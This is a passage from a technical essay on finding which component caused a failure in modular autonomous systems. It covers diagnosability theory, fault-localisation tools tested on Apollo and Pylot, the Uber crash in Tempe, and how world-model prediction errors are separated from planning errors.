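If A1, M1 and M2 all worked, A1 would output 12, so at least one of the three is faulty. De Kleer and Williams call such a set a conflict. A1, M1, M3 and A2 form another, less obvious conflict. If A1 and M1 work, M2 must have output 4. If M3 and A2 also work, A2 should output 10, but it outputs 12.

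A diagnosis must include at least one component from each conflict, so the four minimal diagnoses are A1 alone, M1 alone, M2 with A2, and M2 with M3. M2 cannot be the only faulty component, because its error would also have changed the output of A2.

The evidence so far is not enough to single out a component, but the analysis shows what to measure next. De Kleer and Williams recommend measuring the output of M1, since only this measurement separates the two single-fault diagnoses. Their program makes such choices automatically, starting from a failure probability for each component and picking the measurement that should leave the least uncertainty. For a robot, the equivalent measurements are perception's description and the world model's prediction, which engineers can use only if the robot logged them.

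The method is harder to apply to learned components because no formula gives the correct description of a camera image, whereas anyone can calculate what a multiplier should output. Designers mostly have to compare the outputs of different components instead, so they need to know how many comparisons are enough.

### How much redundancy it takes

When the camera module reports a clear corridor and the laser module reports an obstacle, a third source can show which one is wrong. Suppose an ultrasonic sensor also reports an obstacle. If at most one of the three is wrong, it must be the camera module, because otherwise both of the others would be wrong.

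This argument depends on the assumption that at most one sensor is wrong. Clean glass lets most laser light through, so the camera and laser modules may both miss a glass door that the ultrasonic sensor detects. An investigator who assumed a single error would then wrongly blame the ultrasonic sensor.

Preparata, Metze and Chien (1966), in *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*, worked out the general rule for computers whose units can test one another. In their model, a working unit always returns the correct result about the unit it tests, while a faulty unit may return anything. To identify every faulty unit from a single round of tests, when up to $t$ may be faulty, the system must meet two conditions:

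- It must have at least $2t+1$ units.
- At least $t$ other units must test each unit.

To see why the first condition is necessary, suppose up to two of four units, A, B, C and D, may be faulty, and that A and B are. C and D pass each other and fail A and B. Faulty units can return any result, so A and B may pass each other and fail C and D. The results would be the same if C and D were the faulty pair. With a fifth unit, at least three must be working, and if every unit tests every other, the results are enough to identify the working ones.

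The second condition has a similar explanation. If fewer than $t$ units test the camera module, all of them could be faulty, and their results would then carry no information about the module. The module itself could be working or faulty without bringing the number of faulty units above $t$.

A weaker kind of diagnosis, which Preparata and colleagues call sequential diagnosis, needs fewer tests. Suppose five units form a ring in which each tests the next. If units 1 and 2 are both faulty, the results can be the same as if only unit 1 were faulty. Unit 1 is faulty in both cases, so a technician can replace it and test again. Because this method relies on repairs between tests, it suits a robot in a workshop better than one that is approaching a door.

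The two conditions are not always sufficient. Hakimi and Amin (1974), in *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems*, showed that they suffice if no two units test each other. This restriction matters for robots because comparing two sensors is naturally a mutual test. Suppose the camera and laser modules check each other's obstacles, while the wheel sensor and a gyroscope check each other's turning rate. Both conditions hold for $t=1$, since there are four units and each is tested by another. But if the camera and laser modules disagree, the test results can't show which is wrong, because no other unit tests either of them.

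The full characterisation adds a third condition to exclude such cases. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2021) presents it for a system of $n$ units. For every whole number $p$ from 0 to $t-1$, every group of $n-2t+p$ units must test more than $p$ units outside the group. In the example, the camera and laser modules form a group of two that tests no outside unit, so the system fails the condition.

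### Diagnostic graphs

In their 2022 study, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone adapted these ideas to the perception system of a self-driving car. They monitored four modules of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software: obstacle detectors for lidar (a laser scanner), camera and radar, and a fusion module that combines their results. Each module outputs a list of obstacles.

Antonante and colleagues first list the ways each part can fail, or its failure modes. An output can miss an obstacle or include one that isn't there, put an obstacle more than 2.5 metres from its true position, or give it the wrong class. Each module also has one failure mode of its own, which for the camera and lidar networks is an input unlike their training data. A vector $f$ of zeros and ones records which of the 16 failure modes are active.

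The software then compares every pair of outputs for each of the three output errors, which gives 18 tests. A diagnostic graph connects each test to the failure modes it checks. The graph also contains prior knowledge, such as the rule that a module has failed if its output has failed. The task is to infer $f$ from the test results.

What a result reveals depends on how reliable the tests are. An ideal test fails whenever at least one of the failure modes it checks is active, and passes otherwise. Antonante and colleagues also define a "Weak-OR" test, which may pass if all the failure modes it checks are active, because two detectors can make the same mistake. A "Weaker-OR" test may pass whenever anything is wrong, but never raises a false alarm. They also allow tests that err at random in either direction, for which they use the formula

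$$\Pr(\text{pass}\mid f)=\prod_i (1-d_i)^{f_i}(1-a_i)^{1-f_i}.$$

The product runs over the failure modes the test checks, where $d_i$ is the probability of detecting failure mode $i$ and $a_i$ is the probability of a false alarm for it.

They compare three ways of inferring the faults:

- **Deterministic inference** finds the smallest number of active failure modes that accounts for every failed test. If the camera output disagrees with each of the others, a camera error is the smallest explanation.
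- **Probabilistic inference** uses a factor graph, which multiplies the probabilities of the test results by the prior probabilities of the failure modes. It selects the most probable combination, and can therefore treat a failed test as a false alarm.
- **A graph neural network** learns from labelled examples to classify each failure mode as active or inactive, using the results of the tests connected to it.

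Deterministic inference has a guarantee when the graph is $\kappa$-diagnosable, which means that the test results always identify every active failure mode if no more than $\kappa$ are active. Apollo's graph is 5-diagnosable with ideal tests, 3-diagnosable with Weak-OR tests and 0-diagnosable with Weaker-OR tests. The experiments with deterministic inference assumed Weaker-OR tests, which are the easiest to build, so they did not have this guarantee.

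There is also a statistical guarantee, which applies to all three methods. If a method makes $\hat{h}$ mistakes on average over $m$ labelled examples, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its expected number of mistakes is at most

$$\hat{h}+N_f\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}},$$

where $N_f$ is the number of failure modes. For most of the methods the bound came out below one mistake per graph. However, it assumes that the examples are independent and that future driving resembles them. The examples came from test results collected every 0.3 seconds in a small set of scripted scenes, so they were probably far from independent.

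### How well the graphs identified faults

Antonante and colleagues ran Apollo in LGSVL, a driving simulator that supplied the true position and class of every obstacle. They designed ten difficult scenarios, including a pedestrian stepping out from behind a truck, an overturned truck and two turkeys on the road, and varied the weather and time of day. They collected 1,650 graphs and used 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing.

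They also tried two simple rules. One treats everything that a failed test checks as faulty. The other ranks the modules from most to least reliable (radar, fusion, lidar, camera) and treats the lower-ranked module in each disagreement as faulty. The table gives the percentage of correct identifications for each method, using the tests from a single moment.

| Method | Outputs | Modules |
|---|---|---|
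| Blame everything the failed test checks | 89.09 | 72.12 |
| Blame the less reliable module | 94.65 | 85.61 |
| Deterministic inference | 93.69 | 83.18 |
| Factor graph | 96.72 | 83.03 |
| Best graph neural network | 96.46 | 81.97 |

The factor graph was the most accurate on outputs, but the reliability ranking was more accurate on modules. This suggests much of the accuracy came from knowing which sensor is usually wrong. That knowledge is useful across a fleet but risky in a single investigation, because the ranking attributes every disagreement to the camera, even when the camera is right.

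The accuracy figures also somewhat overstate how well the methods identify faults, because they count inactive failure modes that the methods correctly did not report. When the factor graph reported a fault, it was right 85.22% of the time, but it found only 67.12% of the faults present. It was also worse than the simple rules at detecting that anything was wrong, with an accuracy of 76.67% against 89.09%, because it sometimes classified a real alarm as false.

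For the module figures, the experimenters labelled a module as faulty whenever its output was wrong, even if it was a fusion module that had only passed on a bad input. High accuracy on these labels therefore does not show that a method can find where an error began.

Checks over time can add redundancy. In the 2021 study, Antonante and colleagues corrupted a simulated car's GPS readings for 0.1 to 0.4 seconds. Their monitor compared the GPS, the motion sensor and the fused position estimate, and detected the problem in every run. It never identified the faulty modules using comparisons from a single moment, but it identified them in 46.43% of the runs when it also compared consecutive moments. The bad GPS readings had also corrupted the fused estimate, so there were two faults, and the graph of comparisons guaranteed the identification of only one.

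Comparisons over time work best for brief faults, because a sudden jump in position is easy to notice. They help less when a camera module misses a glass door in every frame, because its consecutive outputs agree.

### What can check each component

All of these tests concern perception. For a robot with a world model and a policy, an investigator needs checks on those components too. The simplest useful set might have one test aimed at each:

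| Faulty component | Camera module against ultrasonic sensor | Prediction against next observation | Action against braking rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | × | × | |
| World model | | × | |
| Policy | | | × |

Perception is the easiest to cross-check, because designers can add sensors.

The robot can check its world model's predictions against the observations it makes anyway. When a prediction and an observation disagree, a second sensor can help determine which is wrong. If the camera module and the ultrasonic sensor agree with each other but not with the prediction, the world model is more likely to be at fault. But as Biteus's example shows, this agreement doesn't prove that perception was right.

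The check on the world model has two other weaknesses. First, each prediction starts from the robot's current state estimate, which depends on earlier perception. If the camera module misses the glass door, the world model will predict a clear corridor, and the next camera reading will seem to confirm that prediction. Second, the robot observes only the results of the actions it takes. If its world model wrongly predicts that braking would make it topple over, it may never brake and so never collect the observation that would expose the error.

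The policy has no comparable check, because no later observation shows what the correct action was. The crash doesn't show that the policy chose badly given what it knew. Designers could compare its plan with one from an independent planner that receives the same state estimate and predictions, but two good planners may disagree, for example by passing an obstacle on different sides. A majority vote among three planners does not solve this, since the planner in the minority may also have chosen a good route. A disagreement is evidence of a fault only if one plan is clearly worse by the planners' shared goals.

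A specification works better where one exists. Suppose a rule requires the robot to brake whenever it predicts a collision. An investigator can check the rule against the robot's logged prediction, whether or not that prediction was accurate. If the robot predicted a collision and drove on, the policy broke the rule, and no error in perception or the world model could explain the violation. Checking the rule against the door's true position would not separate the components, because a robot that never detected the door would fail that check too.

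Specifications may even be easier to write for policies than for perception. Antonante and colleagues noted in 2022 that formal methods have succeeded for obstacle avoidance and compliance with road rules, where engineers can state precisely what the system should do. Defining mathematically what counts as a pedestrian in an image is much harder. But a specification covers only what its writers thought to include. A braking rule would identify the policy fault at the glass door, but not the fault in a policy that waits for hours at a locked door when another corridor is open.

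### When learned components fail together

One objection to the redundancy argument is that learned components may fail together. Antonante and colleagues give the example of two object classifiers trained on similar data. If both assign the same wrong label, comparing their outputs will not reveal the error.

This happened in one of their simulations, when a deer crossed in front of the car in a scenario they had not used for training. At first the radar detected the deer and the camera module did not, so the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. Then the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's. For a few metres the camera and lidar modules both missed it, so their outputs agreed and the alarm disappeared from the screen while the deer was still in the road.

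Shared failures also weaken the preference for the smallest explanation. Suppose the camera module, the laser module and the ultrasonic sensor are each wrong once in 100 readings, and only the ultrasonic sensor reports a door. If errors are independent, the probability that only the ultrasonic sensor is wrong is about 0.0098, and the probability that only the other two are wrong is about 0.0001, so the odds are 99 to 1 that the ultrasonic sensor is the one at fault. Now suppose that half of the camera module's errors come from clean glass, which the laser module also misses. The probability that both are wrong rises to about 0.005, and the odds fall to about 2 to 1.

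The $2t+1$ rule still holds when faults share a cause, because it requires only that there be at most $t$ faults, not that they be independent. But shared causes make it more likely that there are more than $t$.

The probabilistic formula can be misleading here too, because it assigns a test a lower probability of passing when two failure modes are active than when only one is. A test that compares two detectors is more likely to pass when both miss the same deer than when only one does. Antonante and colleagues allow other formulas, so engineers could add a term for joint failures if they had enough examples to estimate it.

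Designers can also partly remedy the problem by combining sensors that work on different physical principles, as the radar did in the deer simulation, or by adding tests that examine one module by itself, such as an estimate of how far an input lies from the training data. Such tests do not depend on another detector being right, although the estimate may itself be wrong. For the deer case, Antonante and colleagues suggest that the test could take into account that an obstacle which has just left the radar's view is unlikely to have disappeared.

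For the delivery robot, a floor plan that marks the glass doors might therefore be a better addition than a second camera. The plan could be out of date, but clean glass would not affect it.

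## Source errors and passed-on errors in modular systems

When a camera module misses a glass door, the log usually contains several wrong outputs. The module's report omits the door, so the world model's picture of the corridor omits it too, and the planner's route leads through the glass. Only the camera module needs repair. Its mistake is a source error, while the other two are passed-on errors because the world model and planner worked normally on bad input.

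The module that looks most abnormal may not be the source of the error. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a real bug in the Apollo driving software that kept a car behind a nearly stationary vehicle it had room to overtake. The prediction module, which forecasts how other road users will move, had wrongly forecast that the vehicle ahead would get in the way. An observer would suspect the planning module because it chose to follow, but that choice was reasonable given the forecast. The bug was in a filter that discarded good forecasts for nearby vehicles, and the repair changed a single condition in the code.

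In the three-way division, a driving program's prediction module belongs to the world model, and its planning module belongs to the policy. The control module, which turns the plan into steering and braking, also belongs to the policy, though more loosely.

The first module found to have an error may not have caused the anomaly. Its error may be harmless, or the checks may have missed an earlier one. Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026) point out in *SETA* that an incomplete check can miss a subtle upstream error, so that a later module shows the first visible symptom.

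### Silencing alarms downstream of a fault

One simple approach uses the dependencies between modules. *Modular Fault Diagnosis Framework for Complex Autonomous Driving Systems* (Orf, Ochs and colleagues, 2024) applies it to automated shuttle buses. Experts drew a graph of which parts of the software depend on which. When a part is in the ERROR state, the monitor sets all the parts that depend on it to IGNORE, so the safety driver sees one alarm instead of several.

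Orf and colleagues tested this by cutting off sensor data. Without the graph, the monitor reported errors in the sensors, localization (which works out the bus's position) and perception, but with the graph, only the sensor errors remained. Localization briefly raised an alarm before the sensors did, so a rule based on timing alone would have identified localization as the source. The sensor alarm came later because the sensor check counts messages over a sliding window and takes time to detect that they have stopped.

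A downstream alarm may have a separate cause even when there is an upstream fault. If an automated bus has both a broken camera and a badly trained planner, a monitor that attributes the planner's alarms to the camera will hide the planner's fault until someone repairs the camera. That is acceptable for a driver who only has to decide whether to stop the bus, but an investigator needs to see both faults.

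The method also depends on the checks it takes as input. Several checks in the demonstrations measure only how often messages arrive or how late they are. A camera module that reports a clear corridor on time would pass these checks even if the corridor were blocked. Orf and colleagues present six demonstrations but no accuracy figures, so it is hard to tell how often the method finds the part at fault.

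### Judging each module by the input it received

A more direct way to separate source errors from passed-on ones is to check whether a module's output was right given its input. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built such checks in *MoDitector* for Pylot, an open-source driving program. They ran Pylot in the CARLA simulator, which supplies the true position of every object.

- **Perception:** The check compares the detected objects with the real ones and gives nearby objects more weight.
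- **Prediction:** The check compares the forecast path with the object's true path, after shifting the true path by perception's error.
- **Planning:** The check looks for collisions between the planned path and the forecast paths of detected objects.
- **Control:** The check compares the car's actual position and speed with the planned ones.

The shift in the prediction check can be written as

$$\bar{p}_{t+k}=p_{t+k}+\Delta p_t,$$

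where $p_{t+k}$ is the object's true position $k$ steps ahead and $\Delta p_t$ is perception's current position error. If perception places a car one metre too far left, a forecast that is also one metre too far left counts as correct. Similarly, a planner that drives into an object perception never reported passes its check.

Wang and colleagues attribute a collision to a module only if that module, and no other, erred in the last half second. They ran two older testing tools that search for collisions regardless of cause. This condition was not met in 47 of the 98 collisions found by one tool and 190 of the 265 found by the other, typically because several modules had erred. The method leaves such crashes unattributed, even though correcting one module might have prevented some of them.

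An error shortly before a crash may not have caused it. When Wang and colleagues added random errors to the forecasts in successful runs, only 17% of the runs failed with errors of up to half a metre, and 45% failed with errors of up to a metre. They therefore checked their attributions by oracle replacement, re-running each crash with the blamed module's output corrected. This prevented 89.2% of the crashes attributed to perception, 89.3% of those attributed to prediction, and all of those attributed to planning or control.

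The two perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look, because Wang and colleagues used immediate braking as the correct output for both planning and control. Braking would probably also have prevented many of the crashes caused by perception errors. The results for perception and prediction are more informative, because those modules' outputs were replaced with the truth about the scene.

In *ACAV*, Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024) allow a crash to have several causes. Their program cuts a recording of an Apollo crash down to the relevant seconds and lists the events that contributed to the crash. In one example, the car overtook a vehicle at an intersection because it had failed to predict the path of a second vehicle. By the time its prediction was correct, it was travelling at 39 km/h and was less than 14 metres from the second vehicle. It decided to yield, but too late. The program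 listed wrong predictions, a bad planning decision and skidding as causes.

ACAV found at least one cause in 103 of 110 recordings. It identified 264 causal events in total, an average of about 2.6 per explained crash. Loss of control accounted for 103 of these events. If each explained crash had one, loss of control does little to distinguish one crash from another.

Sun and colleagues also planted faults in Apollo and collected 1,206 crash recordings. ACAV correctly identified causal events in 96.44% of the crashes triggered by prediction errors and 85.73% of those triggered by planning errors. This task is easier than naming a single cause, because a program that lists several causes has more chances to include the right one.

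### Scoring modules over many runs

MoDitector's checks need a simulator that provides the ground truth. Chowdhury and D'Souza avoid this requirement by testing whether a module's output stays consistent when they distort its input. For example, adding artificial fog to a photograph should not make an object detector report new objects. Software testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation.

Their method, SETA, runs a system on many original and distorted inputs. A run counts as a failure if any module breaks one of its relations. Each module $i$ then gets a failure contribution $FC_i$ and a weight $\alpha_i$:

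$$FC_i=\frac{\text{failed runs in which module } i \text{ broke a relation}}{\text{all failed runs}},\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{FC_i}{\sum_j FC_j}.$$

These scores don't separate source errors from passed-on ones. Suppose a detector finds road signs, a classifier reads them, and 100 runs fail. In 60 of those runs the detector misplaces the sign, and in 40 of those 60 this alone causes the classifier to misread it. In the remaining 40 runs only the classifier errs. The detector's failure contribution is 0.6 and the classifier's is 0.8, so the classifier ranks first, although the detector was the source of more failures.

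Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge that their scores show correlation, not causation. They suggest that sufficiently complete relations would bring the scores closer to causal ones. In the example, though, more relations would help only if they reflected that the classifier had received a bad image.

Chowdhury and D'Souza applied SETA to a vision system for railway maintenance vehicles, in which a detector passes certain objects to specialised classifiers. The detector scored highest under every distortion they list. With fog, it scored 0.45, the speed-sign classifier 0.30 and the main-signal classifier 0.10. They present these scores as values of $\alpha_i$, which should add up to 1. The totals are instead 0.85 for fog, 0.25 for shot noise and 1.05 for brightness, so the scores are better read as a ranking than as shares of the blame.

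A sanity check used SETA to estimate the accuracy of three image classifiers that work side by side. The estimates were within two percentage points of the true values, but they ranked the wrong classifier last because the bottom two were only 0.16 points apart. The check could not test how SETA handles passed-on errors, since none of the classifiers feeds another.

Metamorphic relations also measure stability rather than correctness, so a camera module passes if it misses a glass door in both the clear image and the foggy one.

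### Testing hypotheses against a recording

SETA's scores describe a system's usual weaknesses, but an investigator often has to explain a single failure. Zheng and colleagues developed HINT for this purpose. It uses a recording of a failed run in Apollo, without re-running the simulation.

HINT first aligns the modules' outputs in time, finds the interval in which the car violated a formal rule, and draws the traffic scene from above. A language model turns this material into a written description. The search for the faulty module then runs in a loop:

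1. A language model lists hypotheses about which module went wrong and selects the most promising one.
2. It chooses a prepared diagnostic procedure, which retrieves the relevant evidence from the recording.
3. The procedure checks whether the module's output follows from its inputs and recent observations, whether it fits what the later modules did, and whether it makes sense given the map and the obstacles.
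4. The language model decides what role any inconsistency played in the failure.
5. It drops the hypothesis if the evidence contradicts it. Otherwise it records the suspected fault and, where necessary, makes the hypothesis more specific.

The loop ends when the diagnosis is specific enough or no hypotheses remain. In step 4 the model can choose among four roles, taking into account when the inconsistency appeared, what the module's job is and how much of the failure the inconsistency explains. For the delivery robot, the roles might look like this:

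| Role | Example |
|---|---|
| Source fault | The camera module omits a door that is visible in the image. |
| Propagated effect | The planner chooses a route through the door because no module reported it. |
| Compensatory response | The planner brakes sharply when the ultrasonic sensor detects the door late. |
| Incidental anomaly | The camera module mistakes a plant for a person, far from the robot's route. |

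The sharp braking might be the most unusual event in the log, but it is the robot's attempt to limit the damage. In the failed overtake, the decision to stay behind follows from the forecast, so it is a passed-on error. The source error is the forecast, which does not follow from the observations of a nearly stationary vehicle.

Zheng and colleagues tested HINT on 72 failures in Apollo, 63 caused by faults they planted and nine by real bugs from Apollo's history. They kept a case only if the correct version of the software passed the test and the faulty version failed it, so they knew that repairing the fault would prevent the failure.

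HINT identified the right module for eight of the nine real bugs (88.9%). With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to almost 100%. When Zheng and colleagues removed the scene reconstruction and its written description, leaving only the numerical recordings and the rule violations, accuracy fell to three of nine (33.3%). This drop is large even for a small sample and suggests that much of HINT's success comes from how it presents the evidence to the language model.

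HINT attributed both planted and real faults more accurately than ACAV or a baseline modelled on MoDitector's checks. The baseline flagged any module whose output violated its check, and often flagged modules that had only passed on an error. ACAV did fairly well on collisions but poorly on traffic violations and unfinished manoeuvres, which its causal model does not cover well. The comparison therefore partly reflects the wider range of failures that HINT was designed to handle. The baseline also lacked MoDitector's rule of attributing a crash only when a single module has erred.

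The benchmark also contains no perception faults, so it covers only part of the three-way division. It tests whether HINT can distinguish a wrong forecast from bad planning or control, but not whether HINT can identify a wrong description of the scene. The delay between fault and failure never exceeds five seconds. HINT also assumes one dominant faulty module, and most of its mistakes confuse neighbouring modules, especially when an upstream fault first becomes visible in planning or control, which is when an investigator most needs help.

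### Repairing components by hand

HINT picks the module that best explains a failure but doesn't test whether correcting that module would have prevented it. Such a test requires someone to supply the module's correct output. In an early study of the problem, *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017) paid online workers to supply correct outputs for the modules of a system that captions photographs.

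The system has three components. A visual detector lists words for what is in the image. A language model, which does not receive the image as input, writes up to 500 likely captions from those words. A reranker then picks the caption that fits the image best. Workers corrected the word lists, removed nonsensical or clumsy captions, and chose the best of the reranker's top ten. Nushi and colleagues fed each correction back into the system and asked workers to rate the new captions for 1,000 images.

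| Component repaired | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The designers had expected the visual detector to be the best component to improve, but repairing the reranker helped more. This doesn't mean that the reranker caused most of the bad captions, because it comes last and a better choice there can make up for earlier mistakes if at least one good caption has survived. For 19.2% of the images, most workers found no suitable caption among the top ten. Repairing the language model accounted for \$900 of the \$1,850 total cost and raised the share of satisfactory captions by only 1.5 percentage points.

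Nushi and colleagues describe the components as entangled, meaning that their errors combine in ways that make it hard to tell which component caused a failure. In one example, three components contributed to a caption that mentioned a blender that was not in the photograph. The detector listed "blender" with a low score, the language model built an implausible sentence around it, and the reranker chose that sentence despite the low score.

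Across all the images, the three separate repairs raised the share of satisfactory captions by an average of 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 points, for a sum of 27.5. Repairing everything together raised it by 29.1 points. Repairs that interact strongly on some images can therefore look almost independent in the averages.

Improving a component can also make the system's output worse, which Nushi and colleagues call non-monotonic error. In one example, the detector wrongly listed a computer in a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses. When workers removed that word, the caption got worse, because the language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear with glasses and produced a caption about a person instead.

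The totals weakly suggest the same effect. Correcting only the detector's activity words lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%. Correcting only its object words raised the share to 69.1%, slightly more than correcting both did. Differences this small could be due to chance, but the individual examples show how a correct input can expose a weakness in the next component.

A robot can have the same problem if its engineers have tuned one component to make up for another. Suppose a camera module reports every obstacle as 20 centimetres closer than it is. The engineers have reduced the planner's safety margin by 20 centimetres so that the robot still fits through doors. Correcting only the camera would make the robot scrape the door frames. An investigator who replaced only the camera's output with the correct distances could therefore conclude that the camera had been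 working well. Averaging over orders of repair, as the Shapley value does, could also hide the danger of making this repair alone.

### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) names the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. The report also contains a detailed log of what the software did, which shows how hard it can be to single out one module.

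| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path |
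| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Perception detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Whenever her classification changed, the prediction software discarded her earlier positions. It treated anything classified as "other" as static and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. The software therefore treated a person walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, none of which was crossing.

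The changing labels were perception errors, but they did so much harm only because the prediction software discarded the tracking history. If it had kept the pedestrian's earlier positions, it might have detected that she was crossing, whatever her label. Conversely, if perception had steadily classified her as a pedestrian, even the existing prediction software might have inferred from her movement that she was crossing. Either correction alone would quite possibly have prevented the crash, in which case the crash required both errors.

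The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, but the policy then suppressed braking for one second so that the software could verify the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber had introduced this delay because it was worried about false alarms.

Removing the delay alone would probably not have prevented the collision. The car was about 22 metres away and travelling at 43 mph, or 19.3 metres per second. The software limited its own braking to 7 m/s², at which the stopping distance is

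$$\frac{v^2}{2a}=\frac{19.3^2}{2\times 7}\approx 27\text{ metres}.$$

A separate limit on how quickly braking could build up would have lengthened the stopping distance further. If braking within these limits could not prevent a collision, the software was designed to slow the car only gradually rather than brake hard to soften the impact. The police estimated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which gives a stopping distance of about 21 metres. Immediate full braking might therefore just have prevented the collision, and full braking slightly later would still have made the impact much slower. Earlier errors delayed the warning to the policy, but the policy's response to it was a separate fault.

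The methods described above would have had trouble with this crash. The software reported no sensor or system failures, so a monitor that relied on those reports would have had no alarms to sort. MoDitector uses only the last half second of data. By then the prediction software had placed the woman in the car's path, so MoDitector would probably have attributed the crash to planning alone. HINT can cover a longer period, but the problems began slightly more than five seconds before the impact and involved several modules, so the crash falls outside the conditions that Zheng and colleagues tested.

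After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history, to account for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and to brake in an emergency without the one-second delay. Uber then simulated the crash with a newer version of the software. According to the NTSB, the new version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and started braking early enough to prevent the collision.

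At that point the car was still about 80 metres away and could have stopped by braking at little more than a third of the old limit. So if perception and prediction had worked, the new emergency rules probably would not have been needed to prevent this crash. But the simulation corrected both together, so it can't show whether correcting just one would have been enough.

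## Separating a wrong world model from a wrong choice of action

Uber's modules passed each other labels and paths that an investigator could read, but a latent world model works with vectors of numbers. An encoder turns the camera image into a vector, and a predictor calculates which vector each possible series of actions would lead to. A planner then picks the series whose predicted vector is closest to the vector for an image of the goal. When the robot ends up in the wrong place, the log may contain thousands of predictions and one choice, and it is hard to tell whether the predictions were wrong or the planner chose badly.

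The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) points out that researchers can replace either the world model or the planner and keep the other, so oracle replacement is easier here than in most systems.

### Four places where a planner can fail

Let $z_g$ be the encoded image of the goal and $\hat{z}_H(a)$ the vector that the predictor expects after the $H$ steps of an action sequence $a$. The usual score is a cost, the squared distance between the two:

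$$c(a)=\|\hat{z}_H(a)-z_g\|^2.$$

The planner cannot try every sequence. Most of the planners discussed below use the cross-entropy method (CEM), which draws a few hundred random sequences, keeps those with the lowest cost, draws new sequences that resemble them, and repeats this for 10 to 30 rounds.

Such a planner can fail in its encoding, prediction, score or search. For a delivery robot that has to reach a room shown in a picture, the faults might look like this:

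| Stage | Example of a fault | Component |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | An open and a closed glass door produce the same vector. | Perception |
| Prediction | The predicted vector places the robot beyond a closed door. | World model |
| Score | A dead end next to the room costs less than the corridor that leads to it. | Policy |
| Search | No sequence that the planner draws goes through the open side door. | Policy |

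Encoding errors are hard to separate from scoring errors, because the score measures distances between encoded images. A bad ranking can come from what the vectors contain or from how the planner compares them.

### Objective mismatch

Developers train a world model to match recorded outcomes and then use it to choose actions, which is a different task. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 1,000 world models for a simulated cart that has to balance a pole. Models that were more accurate on data from expert runs tended to earn more reward, but accuracy on data covering the whole range of possible states had no clear relationship to reward.

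They also altered one model by adjusting only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters. This cut its reward from 176 to 98 while slightly improving its accuracy on held-out data. Because they searched for this alteration, the result shows only that such a model can exist, not that training often produces one.

Later work found the same problem without sabotage. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys the remedies proposed since. *ATM* (2026) compares latent world models that predict about equally well but plan differently. Across three tasks, prediction loss was a poor guide to planning success. A better guide was how easily one could infer the action from the encoded states before and after it.

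A world model can have a fault even when its average prediction error is low, and a high average error doesn't show that the world model caused a failure.

### Scoring what really happened

A more direct test is to score the same actions twice, once by their predicted outcomes and once by their real ones. Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, do this in a simulator:

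1. They restore one saved state exactly, including velocities and contacts.
2. They run 300 candidate action sequences from that state and record where each one ends.
3. They compute each candidate's cost from the predicted vector.
4. They compute the cost again from the encoded image of the outcome that really occurred.
5. They compare both rankings with the ranking by physical distance from the goal.

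If the real outcomes give a good ranking but the predicted ones give a poor ranking, the prediction step caused the error. If the real outcomes also give a poor ranking, the problem is in the encoding or the score, and a better predictor would not help much.

They applied the test to LeWorldModel, which learns its encoder and predictor together from images. In PushT, the agent pushes a T-shaped block to a given position. In Reacher, it moves a jointed arm to a target. In TwoRoom, it has to go through a doorway, and in Cube, a robot arm moves a block. The table gives the average rank correlation with physical distance over 64 starting states per task, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

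| Task | Cost from predicted outcomes | Cost from real outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| PushT | 0.193 | 0.631 |
| Reacher | 0.464 | 0.975 |
| TwoRoom | 0.060 | 0.300 |
| Cube | 0.020 | 0.033 |

On Reacher, the encoded outcomes preserve almost all of the correct ranking, but prediction errors destroy about half of it. On PushT, prediction errors also cause most of the ranking error, but the ranking would be imperfect even with perfect predictions.

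On Cube, the goal score itself fails, ranking the real outcomes hardly better than chance. Min and colleagues found the same with four other kinds of world model. Ties between equally good candidates don't explain this, because the correlations stayed near zero for starting states where all 300 distances were different.

LeWorldModel's planner nevertheless succeeded in about 64% of Cube episodes. The 300 candidates came from the last round of a search, when candidates resemble one another, so the score may still be useful in earlier rounds. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) therefore measures the correlation separately for the first round, a middle round and the final best candidates. It uses rank correlation because CEM depends only on the order of the costs, so a score can guide the search well even if its absolute values are far off.

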